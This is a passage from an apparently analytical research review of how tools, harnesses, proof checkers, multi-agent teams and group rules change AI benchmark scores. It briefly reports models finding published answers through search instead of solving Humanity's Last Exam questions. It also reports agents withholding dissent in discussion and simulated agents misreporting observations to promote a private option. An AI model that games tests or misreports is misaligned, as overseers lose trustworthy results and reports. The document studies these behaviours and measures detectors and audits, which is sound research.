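| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% | 53.4 | 2.45 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% | 47.6 | 2.22 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% | 43.6 | 2.13 |

The gain from tools shrinks with each stronger model. Between the weakest and the strongest, the interaction is 43.6 − 58.0 = −14.4 percentage points, or −0.55 in log-odds, so tools and ability look like substitutes on both scales. However, tools removed 70% of Opus 4.8's errors and 76% of Fable 5.1's, which is slight evidence against substitution. The benchmark also has only 100 tasks, which gives the interaction a standard error of up to about 8 points, or 0.5 in log-odds, so the evidence for substitution is modest.

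Tools greatly improve every model, and higher spending doesn't fully explain the gain. Anthropic found that Opus 5 scored much higher with tools than with extra thinking alone, at the same or lower cost.

The interaction differs on other benchmarks in the two cards. The next table compares Opus 4.8 with Fable 5.1, except on Humanity's Last Exam, where the weaker model is Opus 5.

| | Gain for weaker model | Gain for stronger model | Interaction in points | Interaction in log-odds |
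|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | 58.0 | 43.6 | −14.4 | −0.55 |
| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | 7.3 | −0.3 | −7.6 | −0.51 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 7.0 | 4.1 | −2.9 | −0.12 |
| BenchCAD (3D parts) | 24.4 | 40.6 | +16.2 | +0.89 |

BenchCAD is the exception, in that stronger models gain more from tools. The model sees several views of an industrial part and writes code that builds it, and the score is the overlap between its part and the original. With tools, the model can build its part, look at it and correct the code. Stronger models may gain more because a model that sees what is wrong also has to know how to fix it. On Chartography, the tools mainly help a model read an image, which stronger models already do better without them.

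It is also hard to tell from the tables which model is the stronger reasoner. On BenchCAD, Fable 5 scored slightly higher than Opus 5 without tools (0.376 against 0.366), but Opus 5 scored much higher with them (0.821 against 0.675). Skill at using tools is therefore partly separate from skill without them. Newer models may gain more from tools because they had more training with them, and that effect can't be separated from the effect of stronger reasoning in a table of released models.

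Gains from tools are also hard to interpret when scores are near a ceiling. On GDP.pdf, all four models scored between 84.8% and 87.1% with tools, so the vanishing gain for Fable 5.1 could mean that it no longer needs tools or that the remaining criteria are hard to meet for other reasons. Anthropic also tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on 49 research-level mathematics problems, four times each. Its score rose from 91.3% without tools to 93.9% with them, a gain of five correct answers out of 196 when at most 17 more were possible.

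With a search tool, a model may also find the published answer instead of working it out. On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the questions and had another model review every transcript, marking confirmed cases as wrong. An improved detector found three more cases for Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic (2026) corrected the model's score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%. The detected cheating is too rare to explain a gain of several points, but the number of cases that both detectors missed is unknown.

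### Proof checkers and the value of extra attempts

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and from results it has already checked. It would have rejected the faulty step in the proof about cubic roots. Readers don't have to trust the model that wrote a Lean proof, but someone still has to check that the formal theorem means what it is supposed to mean.

Among AI results from 2026, Genewein and colleagues list a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. They also mention a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated, many of them formalised in Lean. Referees could not quickly read so many papers, so a mechanical check is especially valuable. The model behind Claude Fable 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude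 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, so the task was to spell out an existing argument in enough detail for Lean to verify it.

These results show what models and Lean can do together, but they don't include a comparison run without the checker. Zhang and colleagues did measure an effect, and found that letting GPT-5.2 compile its translations of theorems roughly tripled the share that were acceptable.

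A reliable checker makes extra reasoning worthwhile. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. With a perfect checker, the chance of finding a proof is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% after 100 attempts and about 95% after 300. Without a checker, the model has to pick one of its attempts, and if the wrong ones look just as convincing as the right ones, it is right only 1% of the time.

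A less reliable checker limits what more attempts can achieve. Suppose 1 in 100 of a model's proofs is correct, and the checker accepts all the correct ones. If it also accepts 1 in 100 of the wrong proofs, only about half of the proofs it accepts are correct, however many the model writes. If it accepts 1 in 1,000 of the wrong proofs, about 91% are correct. The checker has to be more reliable when correct answers are rarer, so hard problems benefit most from a checker as strict as Lean.

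The same calculation suggests which models gain most. With 100 attempts and a perfect checker, a model with a 0.01% chance of success per attempt gains 1 percentage point, one with a 1% chance gains 62, and one with a 90% chance gains 10. The gain is largest on tasks the model can solve only occasionally. Measured in points, the checker and the model's ability are therefore complements while the model is weak and substitutes once it is strong. Measured in log-odds, the gain keeps growing with ability.

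Real attempts are not independent, so measured gains are a better guide. In Lin and Xu's experiment, a perfect checker choosing among 256 attempts would have helped the model that already had an interpreter almost as much as the text-only model, with gains of about 31 and 33 points respectively.

### When a stronger model no longer needs the help

Software engineering has the clearest examples of substitution. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two harnesses across ten Qwen and DeepSeek models. Mini-SWE-agent gives a model little more than a command line, while OpenCode is a full product with many built-in tools.

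On 300 tasks of repairing reported faults in existing software, OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 for the strongest. That difference is about ten tasks, which would not be convincing by itself, but Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in public results from a related benchmark. Switching from mini-SWE-agent to a harness called OpenHands raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 13.6 points, from 52.8%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's by 5.5 points, from 64.9%. The switch multiplied the odds of success by 1.77 for the older model and by 1.28 for the newer one, so this looks like substitution in log-odds too.

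Among the DeepSeek models, by contrast, OpenCode barely helped R1, helped some of the intermediate models more, and made almost no difference to the strongest, which scored 34.3% with it and 33.7% without. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model can be too weak to use a complex harness or too strong to need it. The benefit rises and then falls, as in the calculation for proof checkers.

The pattern reversed on harder tasks. In ProgramBench, an agent gets a finished program and its documentation and has to write code that behaves the same way. Only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode, which raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.5. Hu and colleagues think that repair tasks depend less on the harness because they follow a fairly fixed routine and usually require changes to only a few files. Developers may also have trained their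 models specifically for such tasks.

A model can also learn to do a harness's job itself. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, trained small models to imitate the records of a model working inside a search harness. In puzzles and bracket-matching tasks, these students never matched the original model with its harness when they were the same size as the original, however much training data they had, but large enough students did. In competition mathematics, a model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 43.6% with a harness that called it 85 times. A student of the same size, working in a single pass, levelled off near 36%, but one with 4 billion parameters closed the gap.

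Gai and colleagues explain this with the problem of finding whether a path leads from one point in a network to another. The model only has to determine whether two given points are directly connected. The harness keeps a list of the points reached so far and queries the model about further connections until it reaches the target or has none left to check. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, a model with a fixed number of layers and a very short chain of thought can't solve every such problem by itself. The proof doesn't cover long chains of thought, and in a separate experiment on arithmetic, models trained to write longer ones matched the results achieved with a harness. The reasoning models of 2026 routinely write long chains, so they can probably do more of what harnesses used to do.

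Some harnesses help a weak model because they contain a stronger model's reasoning. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.17 to 0.22 with a harness it built for itself, and by 0.31 on one platform with harnesses that stronger models built. The stronger models would presumably gain less from their own harnesses, since they could already do much of that reasoning.

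To detect substitution, testers have to run each new model on the same tasks with and without the tool and check whether the gain has shrunk in both points and log-odds. How often a model uses a tool is a poor guide to substitution. As the Qwen models improved, their calls to OpenCode's tools rose from 40 to 72 per task, while OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent fell by more than half. An unneeded harness can also be expensive. The strongest Qwen model read about twice as many tokens with OpenCode as with mini-SWE-agent and scored 2.7 points higher.

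Removing parts of a harness separately is also worthwhile, because some may have become harmful. A component that shortened the record of earlier work cut token use on ProgramBench by more than half, but it lowered the two strongest models' scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points, apparently because it discarded details needed later.

When a tool stops helping a model, testers should try harder tasks before dropping it. OpenCode still helped the strongest models on ProgramBench after it had almost stopped helping them with repairs. ProgramBench may not stay hard enough for long, since Claude Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the benchmark's hidden tests with mini-SWE-agent. However, Anthropic left out 34 unreliable tasks and set no time limit, so that result is not directly comparable with Hu and colleagues' scores.

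## Whether a team of agents beats one agent with the same resources

To test whether a team does better only because it uses more computation, researchers can run the same model on the same tasks in four ways: alone, in a team, alone with as many tokens as the team used, and as several separate agents, with a fixed procedure choosing one of their answers. They then compare how long each run took. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) did all of this in *Avalon-M1* with a model they had trained for teamwork.

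### How an Avalon-M1 team works

The model, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. Every agent in the team is a copy of this model. One copy, the chief agent or CEO, reads the task, decides which specialists to hire (up to eight), and writes their role descriptions and chooses their tools. It can hire and fire throughout the task. Because the copies are identical, specialists differ only in their instructions and in what they have read and done since they were hired.

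The agents share a file system and a message board that resembles Slack. The chief agent creates channels for particular topics, and each agent chooses whether to receive a channel's posts in full, as short previews or not at all. Messages arrive at the start of an agent's next turn, so they never interrupt its work. Agents put longer documents in a shared archive and can read the complete record of any teammate's work. In one data-science task, the agents ranked their models on a common leaderboard, shared useful variables on request and built on one another's results.

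Zarov and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the behaviour behind successful attempts more likely. They added up everything the team earned on a task, compared the total with other attempts at the same task, and gave the same credit to every token that any member had written. A specialist that contributed nothing was therefore rewarded as much as the one that solved the problem. This signal is noisy, but it still improved the teams. Averaged over 16 benchmarks and all team sizes, including a single agent, scores rose from 46.3% to 51.8% during training.

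Each attempt also had a deadline, which rose from two hours to just over five. Without a deadline, a team working in parallel would have earned no more than a single agent that reached the same result more slowly. A separate penalty discouraged the chief agent from hiring fewer specialists than allowed.

About 90% of the training tokens came from teams, so the single agent in the comparisons below was trained mostly for teamwork. A model trained only to work alone might have scored higher, but Zarov and colleagues could not afford to train one.

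### Scores with the same number of tokens

In the token-matched run, the software rejected any answer the agent submitted before writing as many tokens as the team with eight specialists, and prompted it to keep working. In the run without contact, eight agents each did the whole task, and another copy of the model read their answers and working and submitted one.

| Score in % | One agent | Team with eight specialists | One agent, same tokens | Eight separate agents |
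|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (hard proofs) | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| Average of 14 benchmarks | 52.2 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 55.5 |

On hard proofs, the team gained 15.2 points over one agent, but a single agent given the same number of tokens as the team gained 15.0, so the team's gain is not strong evidence for teamwork. Smaller teams did better, scoring 43.7% with two specialists and 45.2% with four. Both beat the token-matched agent, which had probably used more tokens than they did, so a small team may use computation better than one agent on proofs. However, no single-agent run matched the token use of these smaller teams, and picking the best of three team sizes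 after seeing the results favours the team.

The evidence for teams is strongest on JobBench. The score rose from 21.4% with one agent to 30.3% with two specialists, 34.2% with four and 37.0% with eight. The largest team also beat both alternatives, scoring 11.8 points higher than the separate agents. Zarov and colleagues explain that such work has to be divided up and the parts put together. Someone choosing among eight complete answers can't combine the good parts of several.

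Separate agents did best on BrowseComp, where they beat the team by 7.8 points, so starting eight separate searches seems to have been more useful than communicating. Only one of the eight searches has to succeed, provided the selector recognises the right answer. Extra tokens barely helped a single agent, perhaps because an agent that starts with a wrong approach tends to stick with it.

On Terminal-Bench, one agent working alone solved 43 of 89 tasks and the team solved 37. This difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the team helped. SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repairs, gave similarly erratic results: 27.5% for one agent, 35.3% with two specialists and 23.5% with eight.

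The team beat the single agent on 11 of the 14 benchmarks. On those 11, the token-matched agent gained about four fifths as much as the team in total. This figure somewhat favours the team because it leaves out the three benchmarks where the team lost. Over all 14, the team gained 4.1 points on average, the token-matched agent 3.7 (about nine tenths as much) and the separate agents 3.3. Any average benefit from organisation itself was too small to distinguish from zero.

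### What the team saved in time

The team was much faster. Zarov and colleagues calculated the time from records of each run, to exclude delays from busy servers. They assumed that every agent writes 50 tokens a second and reads 15,000, and added the time its tools actually took. They counted a team's time as that of its longest chain of steps in which each step had to wait for the one before. On most benchmarks, only 26% to 50% of the team's tokens were on that chain, compared with all of a single agent's.

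Across 12 benchmarks, the token-matched agent took about three times as long as the team to reach a similar average score. On proof problems, it took 132 minutes per problem and the team took 48. The separate agents also worked in parallel but took 1.8 times as long as the team, because each had to do the whole task and the selector had to wait for the slowest. On Terminal-Bench, they took 106 minutes and the team took 32.

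This calculation assumes there is enough hardware to run nine agents at full speed. It also assumes the single agent can't be made to write faster than 50 tokens a second, although a developer willing to pay for nine agents might prefer to pay for one faster one.

Hiring and planning also take time, so teams are a poor choice for short tasks. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions that take less than three minutes, the team needed three times as long as one agent. In another experiment, Zarov and colleagues limited how long agents could gather material for a research report. The single agent did better with three minutes, and the team did better with five, ten or twenty.

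A single agent can also catch up with a team if it has enough time. EdgeBench allows up to 12 hours of work on open-ended research and engineering problems. Teams of two and four specialists overtook the single agent after about 24 minutes, but they finished only 0.7 and 1.3 points ahead, respectively. The team of eight finished slightly behind the single agent.

### Models that lost from the same structure

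Zarov and colleagues tested two other models in the same team structure. Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA trained from the same base model as Avalon-M1-Mini, scored lower with eight specialists than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, losing an average of 2.7 points. Inkling Small, a larger model, also scored lower on 12 of 16, losing an average of 5.2 points. Avalon-M1-Mini scored higher with the team on 12 of 16, gaining an average of 3.6 points.

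Zarov and colleagues point out that the other two models may have been unfamiliar with the software. Weakness at working alone is unlikely to be the main reason Avalon-M1-Mini gained from a team, since it beat Nemotron 3 Super on 17 of 18 benchmarks when both worked as single agents. The more natural explanation is that hiring, delegating and using a message board are learnable skills that a good single agent may lack.

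A result for one team structure is therefore weak evidence about a model that has never practised with it. A better model may also gain less from a team. Zarov and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues that compared five ways of organising agents, in 260 configurations with the same tools and computation. The gain from coordination shrank as the single agent became stronger, as it did in *TeamBench*.

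### A law for workers and hours

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) matched teams by computing time instead of tokens. Its agents took part in 30 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build accurate predictive models. The score is the percentage of competitors the agent would have beaten.

Each worker in AIRA2 is an agent with its own graphics processor (GPU). A central program stores every solution and its score. When a worker becomes free, the program gives it a promising solution to improve, or sometimes two to combine. Workers therefore build on one another's results without exchanging messages.

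With 24 GPU-hours, one worker scored 56.8 after 24 hours and eight workers scored 59.9 after three hours. This 3.1-point difference is smaller than the standard error of either score, which is about 3.7 points, but it grew to 7.5 points at 144 GPU-hours. The eight workers therefore used compute at least as efficiently as one worker and finished in an eighth of the time.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran eight workers that shared nothing. After 72 hours these workers scored 65.2, close to the 63.5 of a single worker with an eighth of the hardware, while eight workers that shared solutions scored 76.0. This is good evidence that a store of earlier solutions helps, but weaker evidence that teamwork does, because the workers that shared nothing also didn't keep their own solutions and started from scratch each time. Eight workers that each kept improving their own solutions would have been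 a fairer comparison, and would probably have scored higher.

The scores with one to eight workers fit a simple formula. For N workers and t hours, the predicted score is

P = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1),

with logarithms to base 10. The quantity g is the odds of beating a randomly chosen competitor. For eight workers and three hours, g is 0.973 × 0.949 × 1.600 ≈ 1.48, which gives a score of about 60. The measured score was 59.9.

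The formula also gives the best way to spend a fixed number of GPU-hours, C = N × t. The product of the two logarithms is largest when they are equal, so 4.854N should equal 2.631t, and therefore

N = √(0.542 × C).

With 24 GPU-hours, the formula's best split is about four workers for six hours each, with a predicted score of 61. The predicted score is 57 for one worker over 24 hours and 60 for eight workers over three. If the budget doubles, the best number of workers rises by a factor of only about 1.4, and the rest of the added compute goes to running them for longer.

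This law should not be extended far beyond eight workers. Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose a formula in which the score approaches 100 as the number of workers grows, so it can't be evidence that a thousand workers would score nearly 100. It already seems to overestimate the benefit of eight. It predicts that after 72 hours eight workers would score 3.6 points higher than four, but they scored 0.5 points lower, though the scores are too noisy to rule out a real gain. The formula worked fairly well for a newer model. After adjusting it with runs of one and two workers, the researchers predicted the scores of eight workers with a typical error of 3.6 points. They attribute the advantage of more workers to their design, in which workers rarely have to wait for one another, and they don't claim that it holds for agent teams in general.

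### Up to 1,024 agents on one program

In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) tested much larger teams, without a chief agent, on the five hardest tasks in ProgramBench, which include rebuilding the video software FFmpeg and the document converter pandoc. The agents could run the original program but could not read its code or use the internet.

Every agent received the same instructions. Each one read what others had done, announced which part it would work on, wrote the code, compared the code's behaviour with the original program's, merged it into the shared version and chose its next part. Agents posted short notes about facts they had confirmed and approaches that had failed. While rebuilding the PHP programming language, several agents approved a piece of code, but another found a case where it went wrong. The group withdrew its approval until the code's author fixed the problem.

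All teams had six hours, and all used the same model, GPT-5.6-sol.

| Agents | Tests passed, average of five tasks | Tests passed, pandoc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.31% | 33.89% |
| 8 | 20.68% | |
| 32 | 26.52% | |
| 128 | 28.78% | 50.94% |
| 1,024 | | 55.06% |

These gains are useful for someone with a six-hour deadline. On pandoc, 128 agents passed 30% of the tests within half an hour, while the single agent had not reached 30% after two hours. The single agent had a fair chance to use its time, because the software prompted it to look for more work whenever it tried to stop.

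But Zhan and colleagues didn't compare the organisation with a single agent given the same number of tokens, or with a group of agents working separately, so their results don't show that it used its computation well. Judging by the agents' start schedule, the 128 agents had about 700 agent-hours in total and the single agent had six. The organisation therefore used more than 100 times as much agent time to get about 1.5 times the score. Going from 128 to 1,024 agents on pandoc took about seven times as much agent time again and added 4.1 points.

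A single agent would have needed roughly a month to use as many tokens as the team, which may be why nobody tried it. Running 128 separate agents for six hours would have been practical, and picking the best result could by itself have produced a large gain. If separate attempts at pandoc varied around the single agent's score with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 128 would pass about 47% of the tests on average, not far below the team's 50.94%. The agents could have identified a good version by comparing it with the original program. Zhan and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the real variation is unknown, and small differences, such as the 1.4 points between one agent and eight, are hard to interpret.

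Avalon-M1-Mini's results on ProgramBench were similar at that size, with one agent scoring 30.6% and eight specialists scoring 31.2%. Zarov and colleagues also report that Anthropic tested teams of one to 100 copies of Claude Opus 5.5 on 24-hour tasks, and that scores rose with team size but with diminishing returns.

### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

The best-known achievement of a large team of agents is solving the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that it can when a suitable smooth force acts on the fluid. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, then formalised the proof in Lean.

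According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. They used a new internal model considerably more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and they could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The proof took 88 hours. Work on this problem used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

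OpenAI's staff played an important part in organising the work. They asked some groups of agents to prove that smooth flows always stay smooth and others to disprove it. They also set the agents easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved that question in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to others. The successful group received this kind of guidance. During the effort, the staff also replaced the model with a version trained for longer.

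This shows that AI agents, tools and human direction together could solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics in less than four days. Any estimate of what such systems can do has to account for that result, whatever the reason for the success.

OpenAI's result does not show how much the agents gained from working together. Zarov and colleagues, citing an interview with the researcher Noam Brown, write that OpenAI never tried a single agent. The new model might have solved the problem with far fewer agents, or the crucial step might have been giving it the Euler solution. The number of attempts could also matter more than communication. With Lean to check the proofs, 10,000 agents working independently would have a 63% chance of at least one success, even if each had only a 0.01% chance. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, but some of these may have been useless or even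 harmful.

A full token-matched run is not feasible, because one agent would need 82 years to write 130 billion tokens at the 50 tokens a second that Zarov and colleagues assume. For a problem of this size, only agents working in parallel can use that much computation in a reasonable time, which gives teams an advantage even if they use each token no better than a single agent would. Testing for synergy would be more practical on the Euler problem. OpenAI could run 100 separate agents on it for 50 hours, using the same model without access to the solution, and see how often any of them succeeds.

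### Which tasks reward dividing the work

Teams have their clearest advantage when many fairly independent parts must be combined into one product. JobBench is the best example, because the team beat both the separate agents and a single agent with the same number of tokens. Research reports are a slightly weaker example. On the DRACO benchmark, the team scored 57.4% and the separate agents 50.4%, but a single agent with the same number of tokens reached 56.0%.

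Separate agents are a better first choice than a team for a task with one answer that is hard to find but easy to recognise. They beat the team on BrowseComp and are simpler to set up, because nobody has to design a way for them to communicate. Zhou and colleagues could have run the same comparison on the water-wave formula, which was also easy to check.

More computation helps with hard proofs, whether one agent thinks for longer or several agents work together. One agent is enough if time doesn't matter. If time does matter, a team of two to four specialists is worth trying, and it may also find better proofs.

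Most programming is harder to divide, because one agent's change can break another's work. Zarov and colleagues mention an experiment in which 16 agents wrote a compiler and got stuck when they all ran into the same bug. They also note that OpenAI's documentation advises against using several agents when they must often change the same data. Their own model seems to have learned to divide code less often. On three held-out software benchmarks, the share of plans that divided the code by component fell from 62% to 17% during training. More often, one agent wrote most of the code while others tested and reviewed it. *Agensh* suggests that many agents can still be useful on very large programs, especially one like pandoc, whose many file formats can be handled separately.

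Teams can also do badly when every decision affects a shared resource. In KellyBench, which tests how well agents manage a betting fund over a long period, a single agent lost about 4% of its money, while teams of two, four and eight specialists lost 12%, 14% and 23%. This result may not apply to business decisions more widely. In a simulation of running a company, the team of eight earned more than a single agent, though the two smaller teams earned less.

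## Whether rules and shared records do what a stronger model cannot

In an example from *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, three people must decide whether a suspect is guilty. All three know two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Together they have three facts for innocence and two for guilt, but each person sees two for guilt and only one for innocence. A simple vote would convict. The group would acquit only if its members shared the facts that they alone knew. Psychologists call this distribution of facts a *hidden profile*. Being cleverer helps a member only if it leads them to ask what the others know.

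Human groups are bad at pooling facts that are split among their members. In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles. Groups spent much more time on facts that everyone knew than on facts that only one member knew. They were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had every fact, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*.

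AI agents have the same problem. Li, Naito and Shirado built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 hidden profiles, in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025). In one profile, four agents choose a place of refuge. They all know that West City has well-supplied hotels across a bridge, that East Town has shelter and volunteers beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a massive fire has blocked the truck. None of these four facts is enough by itself, but together they make the bridge and the tunnel look unsafe, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

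Across 15 models, groups averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Li, Naito and Shirado also tested people on three of the problems. Discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when the model had all the facts. Discussion therefore closed about half the gap for people and about a third for the model. Larger models, and models that did better alone, were not reliably better in groups, although all of these models are now old.

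A simple rule helped far more than a better model did. On 18 of the problems, GPT-4.1's groups scored 3.7% in ordinary discussion and 92.6% when every agent had to disclose all its facts at the start, so the agents could reason well enough once they had the facts. Under a milder rule, each agent spent two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summarised the evidence before voting. This raised the score to 80.0%. The gain would probably be smaller on typical problems, because GPT-4.1's groups of four averaged 32.1% on the benchmark without either rule.

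Li, Naito and Shirado also tried a shared record. After each round, an extra agent summarised everything disclosed so far. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 17.3% to 71.3%, but GPT-4.1's only from 3.7% to 24.1%. GPT-4.1 may have gained less because its agents disclosed too little for a summary to be useful.

### What agents have to tell one another

Agents that share only their opinions can miss an answer that their combined facts would give them. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse delivered. If both types are equally common, each agent correctly estimates a 50% chance that the delivery matches the order. They learn nothing from each other's estimates and need to share the connector types to find out whether the two match.

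Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, tested three models on 60 more complicated cases of this kind. With every model, combining the agents' probability estimates gave the right answer in 44 cases. When a fixed rule passed on the underlying facts, the final reader got all 60 right. Two of the models had calculated their own probabilities exactly, so better reasoning by the individual agents could not have improved the estimates, and the messages lacked the necessary information. Estimates can be enough when the agents' observations are independent given the true answer. In a task with three separate sensors, a formula recovered the correct joint probability from the agents' estimates with both of those two models.

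Agents may also hide their disagreement. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, compared what agents told their group with how they answered when told that nobody would see the answer. They also worked out when a few correct agents can win over a group that is almost entirely wrong. Let c be the probability that an agent who disagrees with the majority repeats the majority's answer anyway, and a the probability that it then also adopts that answer privately. Let γ be the net rate at which open disagreement moves agents towards the right answer. Each round multiplies the correct minority by

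1 − c × a + (1 − c) × γ.

The minority grows if this is more than 1, which happens when c is below γ / (γ + a). If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the threshold is about 0.55. The minority then grows by 16% a round when agents hide 40% of their disagreements, and shrinks by 17% a round when they hide 70%.

In experiments with nine models, discussion helped less the further a team was above its threshold. Telling agents to answer honestly increased the benefit. Switching off the models' reasoning also increased it, because reasoning models more often adopted the majority's answer privately as well as publicly. A rule against hiding disagreement helps only if agents are hiding it. When Mansuri and colleagues made agents from four models state their private answers, only the GPT-4o-mini teams improved, because agents from the other three models were already stating theirs.

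In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) put a controller in charge of the agents' discussion. In its simplest version, the controller follows fixed rules. When agents disagree strongly, it prompts the one whose view is furthest from the group's to explain that view, and when they repeat themselves, it prompts the one that has contributed least for a new fact. The system made better decisions than fixed turn-taking across 12 models. It also simulates the effect of every possible request before choosing one, so some of the improvement may come from extra computation.

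### The four parts of an institution

Han asks more generally when changing a group's rules is better than using a stronger model. Han defines an institution as having four parts, each with a rough equivalent in a court.

- *Access and reporting*: who may see, produce and pass on information. A court decides who may testify.
- *Admission*: which reports count as evidence. A judge can exclude hearsay.
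- *Updating*: how new evidence changes the shared record. A judge can strike earlier testimony.
- *Presentation*: how the record reaches whoever decides. A jury may receive a summary or a stack of exhibits.

If r is the latest set of reports, V(r) is the part the group admits as evidence. An updating rule U combines V(r) with the old record p to give the new record U(p, V(r)). A presentation rule determines the form in which the decider sees that record. Asking a model the same question several times and taking a vote is not an institution by this definition, because it changes neither the information available to the group nor the rules for acting on it.

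Han's broken versions of a rule keep the procedure but spoil the signal it relies on. In one experiment, agents have public credentials showing their field of expertise, and the institution sends them evidence accordingly. In the control, the steps are the same but the credentials no longer identify the experts. Han measures

(gain with the working signal) − (gain with the broken signal).

If, say, routing by credentials added 40 points and routing by meaningless credentials added 10, the institution would get credit for only 30.

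### Sixteen clue cards

Han's clearest experiment is a puzzle with 12 possible answers, labelled A to L, and 16 clue cards. A card might rule out K and E, but no single card identifies the answer. Each worker, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, receives a few cards and transcribes them into short records. Software compares each record with the original card and puts the correct records in a public table. Another copy of the model then answers from the table.

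Han distributed the cards in different ways. In the first two arrangements, different workers could receive the same card, while in the last, each card went to exactly one worker.

| Workers and cards | Decisive clues in the table | Trials where the table left one answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 workers, 2 cards each | 36% | 0% | 0.26 |
| 3 workers, 4 cards each | 76% | 94% | 0.96 |
| 4 workers, 4 cards each | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

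With the smallest hands, the table never contained enough information to determine the answer, and accuracy was about the same as guessing among four remaining answers. With four cards each, three workers usually supplied enough clues to determine the answer, even though some clues were missing.

The small model with complete routing beat Llama 3.3 70B by 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.72). Llama is almost nine times as large and had the same number of calls, but it had no institution. Even a model that reasons well can't deduce a constraint from a card it never receives.

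This result is less impressive as a model of real work, because software that can compare a record with the original card could copy the card into the table without the workers. When one model can read everything, giving it all the facts is also simple and effective, as the single agents on HiddenBench showed. Routing rules matter more when the material is too long for one model, or when privacy or security rules prevent any one agent from seeing it all.

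The experiment also can't show whether rules and reasoning are complements in the strict sense. The small model reached a perfect score with the institution, so the larger one could have gained at most 0.58 from it. Without the institution, the small model probably scored lower than the larger one, and if so, it gained more from the rules than the larger one could have.

### False reports and repeated reports

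Some of the information that agents share may be wrong. Han put malformed or logically invalid records into the shared pool. Models that reasoned repeatedly over the pool scored 0.00, while a group that checked each record before admitting it scored 1.00. Random guessing would have scored above 0.00, so the bad records misled the models.

Checking only a report's format is not enough. In another experiment, Han changed one report to reverse the meaning of a clue while keeping the correct format. Comparing reports with the original evidence raised accuracy by 0.50 over checking the format alone, and accuracy was not detectably worse than with a clean set of reports.

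Agreement can also mislead when several reports have the same source. Han created groups of reports that all repeated one prominent but false cue. Voting, repeated sampling and free debate all preserved the error. The small model with a rule for checking the original record beat the larger model without the rule by 0.68. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share errors, so such a rule should help most teams of agents.

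Rules for keeping a record current were less successful. When later observations replaced earlier ones, a working update rule beat a broken one by 0.15 with two models and by 0.30 with Qwen 235B. Only the difference with Qwen 235B was statistically significant.

### Audits and violations that nobody can check

Agents may also have reasons to lie. Han simulated simple programs that adapted to rewards and penalties and could gain by promoting a private option instead of reporting what they had observed. Auditing 10% of their reports raised the group's accuracy from 0.265 to 0.535. Making the programs better observers, without audits, raised it only to about 0.40.

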